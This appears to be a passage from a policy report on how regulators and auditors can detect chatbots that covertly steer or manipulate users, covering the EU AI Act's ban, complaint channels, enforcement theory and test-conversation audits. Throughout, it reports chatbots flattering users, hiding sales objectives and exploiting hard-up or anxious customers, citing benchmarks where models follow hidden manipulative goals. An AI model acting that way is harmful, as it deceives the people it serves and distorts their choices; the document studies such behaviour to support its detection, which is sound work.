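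Some steering also leaves no incriminating document for an employee to find. A model can learn to flatter people during training if users reward agreeable answers, so OpenAI's April 2025 update could become flattering without anyone instructing it to. Employees may see only that satisfaction scores have risen. Unless someone at the company tests for the problem, staff have no evidence to report.

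## How does the EU AI Act expect manipulative chatbots to be found?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European law aimed most directly at manipulative chatbots. It bans harmful manipulation, lets almost anyone report a suspected breach, and allows authorities to investigate without a report. The ban has applied since February 2025, but it is narrower than its name suggests, and users can observe only part of what an authority would have to establish.

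### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(a) forbids companies to market or use an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques meet further conditions. They must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

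The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets each condition of the ban. It also looks for a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm, and it reads the ban narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines. The guidelines are not binding, and the CJEU makes the final decision on interpretation.

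The concealed chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop very probably meets the condition on technique. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as ones that aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, usually covertly, and this chatbot was instructed to persuade readers without their noticing. It would be harder to call the chatbot deceptive, because it rarely gave demonstrably false praise. But the Commission also draws on consumer law, under which the CJEU has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

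The ban can apply even if nobody intended manipulation, since a model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The Commission makes an exception for incidental behaviour if the company took suitable precautions against significant harm. An authority investigating an update like OpenAI's, which made its chatbot flatter users, would therefore want to know how the company had tested it.

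Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. According to the European Commission, a persuader is open about its aims and gives accurate information, and advertising is not manipulative in itself. The labelled chatbot persuaded more readers than the concealed one, but by this standard it is much safer legally. The Commission accepts that a notice may not always be enough, because some people may still be deceived after learning that they are talking to a machine.

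### What Anna could not know

According to the Commission, a person making an informed decision needs to understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour. Anna saw five novels but did not know that the shop favoured one of them. Whether this "appreciably" impaired her ability to choose is a matter of judgement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban sets a high threshold and that some of its conditions are highly subjective.

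An authority would normally consider how the technique affects an average member of the targeted group. If the chatbot tailors its manipulation to each person, the authority can instead consider how it affects specific individuals. This could help the late-night customers whom the bookshop's software singles out. A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), protects only people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. However, the Commission says that exploiting other groups can fall under Article 5(1)(a).

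Anna cannot tell whether she would have chosen a different book, but an authority does not need to know this. The European Commission says the effects need not have fully materialised if there is sufficient indication that the technique can produce them. It would accept scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life effects as evidence. The 13.9-point gap between the concealed and neutral chatbots is evidence of this kind, though an authority would need to show that the real shop's chatbot worked in a similar way. Instead of proving the effect, an authority could use the shop's instructions to prove that the shop aimed to distort choices.

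The bookshop would probably escape the ban because the last condition requires significant harm. The Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers its severity and duration, the number of people affected and their vulnerability. But it says that the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant". Suppose the 139 steered customers in every 1,000 each get a book worth €2 less to them than the one they would have chosen. A shop with a million customers would cause €278,000 of harm in total, but each steered customer would lose only €2.

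The same technique could break the law if the chatbot sold investments or insurance. The ban could also cover some companion apps but not others. The Commission's example is an app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour, which could be significant harm. The ban does not cover an app that holds people's attention by seeming human but does not foster an unhealthy attachment. Telling these two apps apart may take months of observation, because psychological harm can build up slowly and may not be apparent at first.

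| Condition | What a user could know | What could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | The chatbot praised one option more than others | The company's instructions, or a comparison of many conversations |
| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | Little, if she does not know what the company concealed | Instructions, and experiments on what users understand |
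| A decision she would not otherwise have taken | Nothing reliable | A comparison of steered and unsteered users |
| Significant harm | A large loss or a crisis, but perhaps not its cause | Financial or medical records, and data on many users |

Consumer law fits Anna's case better because, as the Commission notes, the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices do not require significant harm. She or a consumer group could report the shop under those rules, but she would still have to suspect the shop first.

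### A right to complain without a right to a decision

A complainant does not have to prove any of these conditions. Article 85 (current text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*) lets any person or organisation with "grounds to consider" that someone has breached the Act complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems. The complainant need not be a victim, so a researcher who discovered the bookshop's secret instructions could complain, which the new GDPR procedure would not allow.

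Article 85 gives complainants much less than the GDPR, which entitles them to a proper investigation and an answer. A market surveillance authority only has to take complaints "into account" in its work and follow its own complaints procedure. Article 85 sets no deadline and does not entitle the complainant to an investigation or a decision, though national procedures may offer more.

Article 85 does not provide compensation either. The European Commission's *Recital 170*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies and that the right to complain is additional to these. Anna would have to seek her money back under consumer or contract law. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, but that right does not cover a book recommendation.

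A complaint can still lead to a large fine. The maximum for prohibited manipulation is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a bookshop with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. When setting a fine, an authority also considers how it learned of the breach, in particular whether the company reported itself.

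The lighter duty to complainants could leave authorities more time to look for unnoticed harm. The hypothetical data protection authority described earlier had time for only 30 own-initiative investigations because each complaint took six hours. If it needed only one hour to read and sort each of its 10,000 complaints, it would have 65,000 hours left, enough for 130 investigations, including any that a complaint prompted. But authorities could also set aside a well-founded complaint, and the complainant would have little in the Act to help her object.

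### The AI Office's complaint form

The AI Office supervises some AI systems itself and receives complaints about them through an online form. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that the form's page was current as of 31 July 2026. People and organisations can use the form in any official EU language. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists who can use it, including consumers, companies and public interest organisations.

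Complainants must give their name and contact details, state the country where the incident occurred, and describe the alleged breach in detail. The European Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially and to tell people if their complaint falls outside the AI Office's remit. It may pass a complaint to a national authority if the complainant consents.

These requirements are reasonable when someone reports a visible problem, since investigators may need to ask follow-up questions. But some people will not want to put their name to an account of how a companion app manipulated them, just as shame or embarrassment kept some of the Australian fraud victims from reporting. Someone like Anna could describe her conversation in detail, but not the hidden instructions that make it suspicious.

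The form is not for breaches of other EU laws or national law, so a complaint based only on consumer protection law should be filed elsewhere. It also excludes complaints under Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which cover developers of general-purpose AI models, the models underlying many products.

### A duty to test that users cannot complain about

According to the European Commission, the duties in these articles include evaluating the most advanced models and assessing and reducing their systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to the public or society. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that companies following the code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to ALLAI's *GPAI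 COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they must also develop scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world.

The form therefore doesn't cover the duty to assess manipulation. A user can complain that ChatGPT manipulated her, because ChatGPT is an AI system, but not that OpenAI failed to assess whether the underlying model could manipulate people.

A separate complaints channel covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55, but only "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, can use it. If the bookshop built its chatbot this way, it could complain about the model's developer, but its customers could not. PPC Land points out that such a company would have to give its name when complaining about a supplier it depends on. Employees of the developer can use the anonymous whistleblowing tool.

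This gap may not matter much, because the duty to test does not depend on complaints. The code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits companies to a full risk assessment before they release a model and continuous monitoring afterward. They must also report to the AI Office. Article 89 of the *EU AI Act* lets the office monitor developers without waiting for a complaint.

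Some developers already test for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and has introduced an exploratory warning level for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour, possibly causing severe harm. But the methods are still developing. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where a taskforce of companies that had signed the code discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

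Tests of the model also cannot show how a particular shop will use it. A developer could assess its model carefully and still not know that one of its customers, a bookshop, had told the model to favour a certain novel. Under the code, developers should consider foreseeable uses of their models in other software, but its drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, which would not include a bookshop.

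### Who supervises which chatbot

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office a much larger role. The office is now solely responsible for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, which, according to PPC Land, include Facebook, TikTok, Google Search and Amazon's store. National authorities supervise most other systems, as well as companies that only use another provider's system.

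| Chatbot | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, on OpenAI's own website | AI Office | OpenAI develops both the model and the chatbot |
| A shopping assistant built into Amazon's store | AI Office | The store is a very large online platform |
| A companion app that rents another company's model | National authority | Different companies develop the model and the app |
| The chatbot in Anna's bookshop | National authority | The shop rents the model and is not a very large platform |

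A user often can't tell whose model she is talking to, so she may not know where to complain. The AI Office can redirect a misdirected complaint, but only if a national authority is ready to receive it.

In March 2026, many EU countries did not yet appear to have a market surveillance authority for the AI Act. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. Seven months after that deadline, Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, counted only eight of the 27 countries on the European Commission's list of contacts. The eight in the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* include Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, whose decisions were still awaiting final adoption. The list is only a rough guide to which authorities were working, because a country can have active officials before it is listed, and a listed authority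 may have few staff who understand chatbots.

Unlike the GDPR, the Act doesn't give one country's regulator the lead in cross-border cases. A national authority whose case affects other countries must inform the Commission and the authorities in those countries, and the Commission can decide whether the Act bans the practice. This may avoid the long wait for one country's regulator, but Marcelin cites researchers who warn that enforcement by so many national authorities could be uneven.

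A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to assess the case. The office must reply within four months, saying whether it will act and, if not, why. Article 85 sets no such deadline for replying to a member of the public who complains about the same company. She may therefore do better to persuade her national authority to make the request, if it has the time and agrees that the evidence is strong enough.

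### Powers that do not depend on a complaint

The European Commission expects complaints from individuals to be "an essential contribution to an effective enforcement of the AI Act". This expectation is optimistic for subtle steering, which few people notice. Complaints could still contribute a good deal if they come from researchers, relatives and consumer groups, who can all complain under Article 85.

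The EU AI Act does not make enforcement depend on complaints. National authorities can act on their own initiative, monitor AI systems remotely, and demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. The AI Office can inspect premises and order a company to provide access to an AI system, explain how it works, and keep relevant data. Companies that refuse face daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover.

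The AI Office needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a formal investigation, and it may not have them if nobody has noticed anything. But it can use its information-gathering powers before that stage, on its own initiative. For example, it could ask the provider of a shopping assistant on a large platform for the assistant's instructions and discover a bias that no customer had reported.

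These powers allow proactive enforcement but don't guarantee how much will occur. Data protection authorities can also investigate on their own initiative, but handling complaints often displaces this work. AI Act authorities have a lighter duty to answer complaints, which may help, but they still need staff. In 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who led drafting of the code's safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The 2026 amendment requires "adequate resources" for the office, subject to the EU budget, and lets it recover the costs of a case from a company that broke the rules.

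It is too early to judge the results, because most of the Act has applied only since 2 August 2026. The European Commission gives no complaint numbers on the page for the AI Office's form. The office must publish its decisions on breaches and on companies' binding commitments, and member states must report their fines to the Commission every year. Neither duty requires a count of complaints or a record of how each case began, so even after several years the public may not know whether complaints or the authorities' own checks found more manipulation.

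## When should a regulator go looking instead of waiting?

The EU AI Act lets authorities investigate without a complaint but leaves them to decide how much time to spend looking for breaches. Scholars of regulation have studied this choice for decades, mostly in places like nursing homes, factories and fishing ports. People in those places can often see what is happening when no inspector is there, but someone talking to a chatbot may not see what is happening even in their own conversation.

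### A pyramid that starts with persuasion

Governments in many countries have adopted some form of responsive regulation, which Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed in *Responsive Regulation* to settle an old dispute over whether to punish companies or persuade them. The regulator begins with persuasion, moves up a pyramid of increasingly severe sanctions if the company does not cooperate, and moves back down if it then starts to. In one of their examples, the steps are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary closure and permanent loss of a licence. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there.

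The intermediate penalties matter because a regulator that can only close a business will rarely dare to do it, and companies know this. With a range of penalties, the regulator can respond to each refusal with a slightly harsher one, and the severe penalties it holds in reserve make companies more willing to listen at the mildest stage. Ayres and Braithwaite also believe that many managers want to obey the law as well as make money, so a regulator that opens with threats may lose cooperation it could have had without them.

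Suppose an insurance company's chatbot quietly steers customers towards the policies that earn the company the most. The table adapts the pyramid to this case.

| Step | What the authority does | What it has to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Asks the company to stop favouring these policies | That the chatbot favours them |
| Warning | Sets a deadline and threatens a fine | That the steering continued after the request |
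| Fine | Imposes a penalty | Enough to prove the breach in court |
| Suspension | Orders the company to switch off the chatbot | That the steering continued after the fine |
| Return to persuasion | Relaxes its supervision | That the company has really changed |

An authority that relied on complaints might never reach the first step. It could also misread the company's response to a warning. If the insurer responded by making its chatbot more discreet, complaints might fall by about a third, which is the difference in reported bias between the openly persuasive and the concealed chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study. The authority would think the warning had worked and move down the pyramid when it should move up.

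Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail with a company that cares only about profit and meets the regulator only once, which they say is common in fraud. Their strategy works best when the company and the regulator deal with each other repeatedly. An insurer and its regulator may do so for decades, but the regulator will regard the insurer as cooperative for as long as the steering stays hidden.

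### Detection as a task of its own

Baldwin and Black (2008) object in *Really Responsive Regulation* that theories like this one cover responding to breaches in much more depth than finding them. They divide enforcement into five tasks: detecting breaches, developing tools to deal with them, applying those tools, assessing the results and modifying the approach. Poor detection undermines the other four. A regulator that doesn't know how many breaches it misses can't tell whether its penalties work or whether it needs new ones.

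Baldwin and Black's main example is sea fishing in England. Boats move around, the coast has many landing sites, and inspectors had the money to check only a small proportion of vessels and catches. The quota system therefore relied heavily on fishermen reporting their own catches, and many under-reported them. The National Audit Office, which examines UK government spending, called the number of undetected breaches "impossible to determine". Baldwin and Black say detection is also especially hard in the mis-selling of credence goods, a category that would include the insurer's advice.

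How a regulator punishes can also affect what it finds out. When the UK's environment department prosecuted farmers under vague rules on cultivating land, the bitter litigation led the National Farmers Union to stop cooperating with it. Ayres and Braithwaite similarly noticed that inspectors who arrived like tough law enforcers learned little, while friendlier ones learned enough to be tough later.

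Inspections can also prompt reports that a regulator would miss by waiting. In the nursing homes that Braithwaite studied in the United States and Australia, inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from staff. Some managers in nursing homes and coal mines even showed inspectors hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. An engineer at the insurance company who would never write to an authority might answer a visiting inspector's question.

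### Fire alarms and police patrols

The best-known names for looking and waiting come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which discusses how the US Congress supervises government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress searches for problems itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list its methods as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies and report problems.

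McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress has good reasons to prefer alarms. With patrols, Congress spends much of its time examining agencies that have done nothing wrong, yet it can examine only a small sample of what agencies do. Alarms direct attention to problems that bother somebody, and outsiders bear much of the cost. Politicians also earn more gratitude for fixing a problem voters have complained about than for finding one nobody had noticed.

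The argument about gratitude explains how politicians behave, but it is a poor guide for a regulator, whose job is to prevent harm whether or not anyone thanks it. The arguments about cost apply to politicians and regulators alike. Baldwin and Black agree that relying on complaints saves public money and keeps a regulator responsive to public concerns. But they warn that a regulator that mostly reacts may set its priorities by chance and short-term worries, neglect the most important risks and do little to prevent harm.

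Complaints also make it harder for a regulator to ignore a powerful company. A regulator that always chooses its own targets can avoid the companies with the best lawyers, and nobody outside would know. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that under their own approach, officials who cooperate closely with an industry may start to serve it. They recommend giving citizens' groups a formal role in regulation, partly to prevent this.

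However, complaints can alert a regulator only if somebody notices the harm. *Incognito Consumer Harm* (Kim, 2026) gives examples that victims mostly cannot notice, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that secretly records video inside people's homes and a dating app that keeps photo IDs it promised to delete. Because the victims do not complain, such practices come to light mainly through leaks, hacks and whistleblowers.

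Kim criticises scholars who describe harms as invisible and then propose bans or higher damages, because these remedies take effect only after someone discovers the harm. Kim wants reforms to begin with detection, and notes that US agencies do not routinely audit products for concealed design choices. Kim also argues that American courts often fail to recognise this kind of harm even after it is discovered, so better detection would not be enough unless the law also changed.

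### When reported cases mislead

Reported cases can give a regulator a misleading picture of a problem as well as an incomplete one. *Invisible harms* (Sparrow, 2010) explains why some harms stay mostly hidden. Fraudsters study detection systems and design schemes to evade them. Victims of blackmail or domestic violence know what happened but often do not report it. In bribery and drug dealing, everyone involved takes part at least partly by choice. The insurer's chatbot belongs with the frauds, while someone too embarrassed to report a manipulative companion app is closer to the blackmail victim.

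A survey can uncover harms that victims know about but haven't reported. *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization* puts the true level of victimisation at two to three times that of reported crime. But a survey would not reveal what Wood calls "faceless harms", injuries to a person's lifetime wellbeing that the person never consciously experiences. One of Wood's examples is when algorithms sort people and some of them lose opportunities.

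In his testimony to the US Senate on health care fraud, Sparrow (2009) argued that for any invisible problem "effective control begins with valid measurement". Estimates of losses to fraud ranged from 3% to 14% of spending, while the industry spent only about 0.1% on checking. Sparrow thought control budgets might have to grow ten- or twentyfold, but that no politician could defend such an increase without a reliable figure for the losses. Until there was one, people could choose whichever estimate suited their interests. An AI authority that wants more staff to look for manipulative chatbots has the same difficulty, because it cannot show how much there is to find.

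Sparrow described the method to Corporate Crime Reporter (2009) as picking a random sample of insurance claims and reviewing each one seriously to find out whether the insurer should have paid it. The US government had been doing something like this since the 1990s for Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people. The first study found that 14% of spending was improper, or $23 billion a year. Later studies put the share at 6% to 7%, and the Clinton administration said it had halved the problem.

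But the reviewers did not visit doctors, contacted few patients, and assumed that the medical records they received by post were truthful. A doctor who invented both a treatment and the record of it would have passed the review. Congress's audit office confirmed that the method was not designed to catch claims for services that nobody had provided.

A random sample is misleading if the reviewers cannot recognise the harm. Reviewers who checked the insurer's chatbot conversations only for false statements might find almost no harm, because a chatbot can steer people without lying to them.

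Sparrow also warns against treating each visible case as an isolated mistake. Medicare had paid claims for patients who were already dead, and its inspectors recommended rejecting such claims automatically. Sparrow imagines a crook called Billy who bills Medicare for invented treatments using a stolen list of patients. Perhaps one in a hundred people on the list is dead, but Billy does not know which. He learns from each automatic rejection which name to remove, and Medicare pays the other 99 claims. An official who investigated Billy after the first dead patient could uncover the whole scheme.

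The insurer might learn from complaints in the same way, by refunding every customer who complains about the chatbot and adjusting the software to leave similar customers alone. A regulator that closed each case after the refund would help the company find out which customers are likely to notice the harm. The regulator would do better to treat even one credible complaint as a reason to examine how the chatbot treats everyone else.

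Complaints can sometimes show which groups suffer most. Dai (2025) and three co-authors developed a statistical test for reports as they arrive, and identified conditions on people's reporting behaviour under which the reports reveal real differences in rates of harm. For example, suppose that people who use the insurer's chatbot late at night make up 20% of customers but 40% of complainants. If both groups report the same share of the harms they suffer, the late-night customers suffer harm about 2.7 times as often:

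(40 / 20) ÷ (60 / 80) ≈ 2.7

But if late-night customers are 2.7 times as likely to report the same harm, the two groups may be treated equally badly. The authority cannot tell from the complaints alone whether late-night customers are harmed more often or only report more often, so it needs outside evidence on how often each group reports harm.

### What a fine is worth to the company

The chance of detection also determines how much a company has to fear from a fine. The simplest version of deterrence theory is a multiplication:

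expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

The AI Act's maximum fine for prohibited manipulation is €35 million for a large company with a turnover of up to €500 million. If such a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting caught, the threat is worth €35,000:

0.001 × €35,000,000 = €35,000

If the company expects to earn €2 million from steering its customers, it comes out far ahead on average. To remove the incentive at these odds, the fine would have to exceed €2 billion, which the Act allows only for companies with a turnover above about €28.6 billion. Alternatively, the authority could keep the €35 million fine and raise the chance of detection to about 6%.

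Sparrow also includes the chance of conviction after detection. If half of detected cases end in a fine, the expected penalty falls to €17,500. In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine. But Sparrow reports that criminologists consider detection and conviction more important than severity, because offenders who expect to get away with it don't think much about the sentence. Legislators can raise a fine by amending a law, while better detection takes skilled staff and years of work, so politicians understandably prefer higher fines.

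The formula leaves out reputation, which Ayres and Braithwaite consider an important deterrent. A scandal might cost a well-known insurer more than the fine. But a scandal can happen only if someone discovers the harm, so this loss has to be multiplied by the same small chance. If a scandal would cost the insurer €100 million in business, the expected penalty rises only from €35,000 to €135,000.

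Professional norms do not depend on detection. An engineer may refuse to write the secret instruction simply because it is wrong. Ayres and Braithwaite describe managers as having several "selves", including one that wants profit and another that wants to act responsibly, and they think adverse publicity matters more for shaping consciences than for frightening people. Such norms may well restrain many companies that would gain from cheating. But employees can object to the steering only if they know about it, and they may not know if it arose during training.

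The formula also leaves out rewards. Braithwaite later added "pyramids of supports" to the pyramid of sanctions. Regulators use these supports to encourage the best companies to raise their standards, and then to pull the others up after them. For example, an authority might publicly credit an insurer that tests its chatbot for steering and publishes the results. Those results would also give the authority information it would otherwise have to find itself, although a company that deliberately steers its customers is unlikely to volunteer.

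Companies do not know their true chance of getting caught, so their behaviour depends on their estimate of it. An authority that inspected a few chatbots and publicised the results might therefore deter companies it never inspected. The effect would wear off if the inspections stopped or if companies noticed that inspectors kept missing problems.

### Lessons from workplaces and factories

Research on labour inspection shows how much complaints can miss. Weil and Pyles (2005), in *Why Complain?*, compared workers' complaints to US labour inspectors with estimates of how often employers broke the law. They estimated that there were about 130 overtime violations for every complaint, and the industries with the most violations were often not those with the most complaints. Workers can check their payslips, but many do not know their rights or are afraid of losing their jobs. Chatbot users have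 less to fear from complaining, but they have no similar record to check.

In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied inspections that nobody had requested. California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen some businesses in hazardous industries to inspect. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar businesses that the agency could have chosen but did not. At the inspected businesses, injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% relative to the others. Because the selection was random, the inspections are the most likely explanation.

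Random visits were less effective in a study in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator to double the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories, and assigned the extra visits at random too. Compliance improved only slightly. When inspectors chose which factories to visit, they concentrated on those they suspected of polluting most. The researchers estimated that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

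These results are compatible because an inspection can be worth making even if a better-chosen one would have achieved more. The Californian study compared random visits with no visits, while the Indian study also compared them with visits that experienced inspectors had chosen.

The Indian result depends on inspectors having some idea of which factories are the worst. A new AI authority has few past cases to learn from, and a chatbot that is good at steering its users shows little outward sign of doing so. Its officials' suspicions may therefore be much less reliable than the Gujarat inspectors'. Random checks could give officials the experience to choose targets well later.

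Baldwin and Black describe a similar problem with risk-based regulation, in which regulators score each company and concentrate on those with the highest scores. These scores tend to reflect familiar risks, and can miss new risks and small losses spread over many people, such as those from a chatbot that costs each customer a few euros. Random inspections help correct this, and an official British review recommended them in 2005 as a supplement to risk scores.

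### How data protection authorities choose

Many European data protection authorities say they want to look for breaches. *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR* drew on a survey of 18 authorities and 16 interviews with current and former staff. It rated each authority's strategy on how broadly the authority monitors companies and how severely it punishes them. Almost half the authorities rated medium to high on both.

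Many authorities lacked the money and expertise to put their strategies into practice. Some with few resources still chose to monitor broadly, but their actions did not match their plans. This fits what officials told FRA about complaints crowding out their own investigations. It also means that an AI authority's published strategy will be weak evidence of how actively it looks for harms.

Authorities whose stated strategy was mild still carried out many investigations and imposed many fines if their budgets were linked to the fines they collected. Bulgaria, Hamburg and Slovakia have such a link, and Slovakia and Bulgaria have the highest fine rates of the five authorities in the earlier comparison. With so few authorities, this pattern doesn't prove that the money caused the fines. Even if it did, this might not help victims of subtle manipulation, because an authority that needs income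 from fines has a reason to pursue breaches it can prove quickly.

### Which approach suits which harm

Complaints work well for harms that people notice quickly, can trace to a company and have a reason to report, such as billing errors. Inspectors looking for these errors would mostly find what customers were about to report anyway.

A regulator should look for harms itself when victims cannot see them or when each victim loses too little to bother complaining. It should also do so when the first complaint would come too late, as with a companion app that could contribute to a suicide. But the regulator must be able to recognise a breach. If it can't, as with the Medicare reviewers, its inspections may reassure the public without protecting anyone.

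Most authorities will need to both follow up tips and look for breaches themselves, and it is difficult to decide how to divide their time. Suppose an authority can inspect 100 companies a year, 5% of all companies use unlawful steering, and inspectors always recognise it. Random inspections would find about five breaches a year. If 30% of the tips it receives are correct, following up 100 tips would find 30, so ignoring them would waste good information.

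However, the regulator would learn very little from those 30 cases about companies that nobody suspects. If it spent 80 inspections on tips and 20 on random checks, it would find about 25 breaches a year instead of 30, but it would begin to learn how common breaches are among all companies. One year would not be enough, because there is a 36% chance that 20 random checks would find nothing. After five years and 100 random checks, that chance would be less than 1%.

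## Can test conversations reveal manipulation?

Auditors can check a chatbot for unlawful steering by holding test conversations with it, either openly or while posing as users. A single conversation proves little, so they hold many and compare them.

### A matched test, step by step

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out something close to an audit of 15 language models. An auditor begins by choosing a suspected practice, and they chose one in which an assistant on a company's website exploits a customer's troubles to promote what the company wants to sell.

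The auditor then writes user profiles. The researchers prepared 540 everyday decisions in areas such as travel, insurance and health, each with a fictional company, a customer, a question and two options. In one, an airline customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund.

The next test uses pairs of conversations that differ in one feature. In one pair, one customer wrote "Money is extremely tight for me right now", while the other wrote that money was not an issue. Because everything else in their messages was the same, a consistent difference between the replies must come from what they said about money. Other pairs varied whether the customer was anxious, understood the subject or had anyone to talk to.

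Even an honest assistant should answer a hard-up customer differently, so scoring the replies needs a careful rule. Jiang and colleagues called a reply exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the company's option, decide at once or stop asking others. Sympathy did not count. Two language models labelled all 619,600 replies, and two people checked 300 of them without knowing which model had written each reply or what instructions that model had. The two people agreed closely on whether a reply pushed an option, but less closely on whether it exploited the customer.

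Finally, the auditor compares exploitation rates. Instructing the nine open-source models to promote an option raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their financially comfortable twins, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for their twins. Customers with nobody to talk to fared no worse than their twins, and those who admitted knowing little fared slightly better. Fourteen of the 15 models followed the company's instruction. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, so a company's choice of model affects how easily it can manipulate customers.

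The researchers had an advantage over an outside auditor because they wrote the hidden instructions themselves. They first asked each model 20 times which option it recommended, then told it to promote the other one. An auditor of Anna's bookshop would not know which title the shop favours and would have no neutral version for comparison. An auditor who knew which model the shop rents could send it the same requests without the shop's instructions. An auditor could also count how often one title appears in answers to readers it does not suit.

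### How many conversations are enough?

The number of conversations depends on how large a difference the auditor wants to detect. Researchers often accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With two groups of equal size, a standard approximation for the number needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

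Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. In the bookshop experiment, 40.7% of readers chose a sponsored book from the concealed chatbot and 26.8% from the neutral one:

n = 7.85 × (0.241 + 0.196) / 0.139² ≈ 178

An audit would therefore need about 180 people per group. They must be real people choosing books, because the two percentages measure people's choices, not what the chatbot wrote. The table applies the same formula to other results from Salvi and colleagues and from Jiang and colleagues.

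| What the auditor compares | Rates | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who chose a sponsored book, concealed and neutral chatbot | 40.7% and 26.8% | About 180 people |
| Readers who reported bias, same two chatbots | 14.6% and 10.7% | About 1,140 people |
| Replies that push the company's option, open instruction and no instruction | 54.1% and 13.9% | About 20 replies |
| Replies that push the company's option, secret instruction and no instruction | 26.2% and 13.9% | About 160 replies |

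Detecting steering by asking readers what they noticed would take more than six times as many people as observing what they chose. A modest study of readers' choices can therefore detect steering that most users miss.

These figures are minimums. If the true gap is half as large, the auditor needs roughly four times as many people. Repeating one request 180 times provides less information than making 180 different requests, because the replies will resemble each other. An auditor who tests 20 suspected practices, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the company is innocent. Lowering the risk to 0.25% per test corrects for this, but raises the bookshop sample from about 180 to about 340 per group.

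### What benchmarks have found

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. It uses 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour, such as favouring the developer's own products or posing as the user's friend. The 14 models tested, all now old, behaved in these ways in 48% of conversations on average, ranging from 30% to 61% across models. Ordinary users would probably see less of this, because most aren't trying to provoke it. *DarkBench* also could not systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, which is where a bookshop would hide its preference for one title.

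Newer benchmarks use longer conversations. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a hidden objective in each of 1,000 situations and scored 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 out of 150 points. Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies, and flat denial of facts never appeared in the 13,000 conversations. The scores were based partly on the models' private reasoning, which an outside auditor may not be able to read.

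The largest of these projects, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), covers much more than manipulation. It ran 48,540 conversations with ten leading models, using matched teenage and adult users. The models avoided the harmful behaviour under test in only 53.1% of evaluations. A language model did the scoring, and a majority of human experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

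### What a simulated customer cannot show

CogManip and ImpactBench both used a language model to play the user. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, and it lets researchers test how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager without putting one at risk. Simulated conversations can show what a chatbot does, but they are poor evidence of its effect on people.

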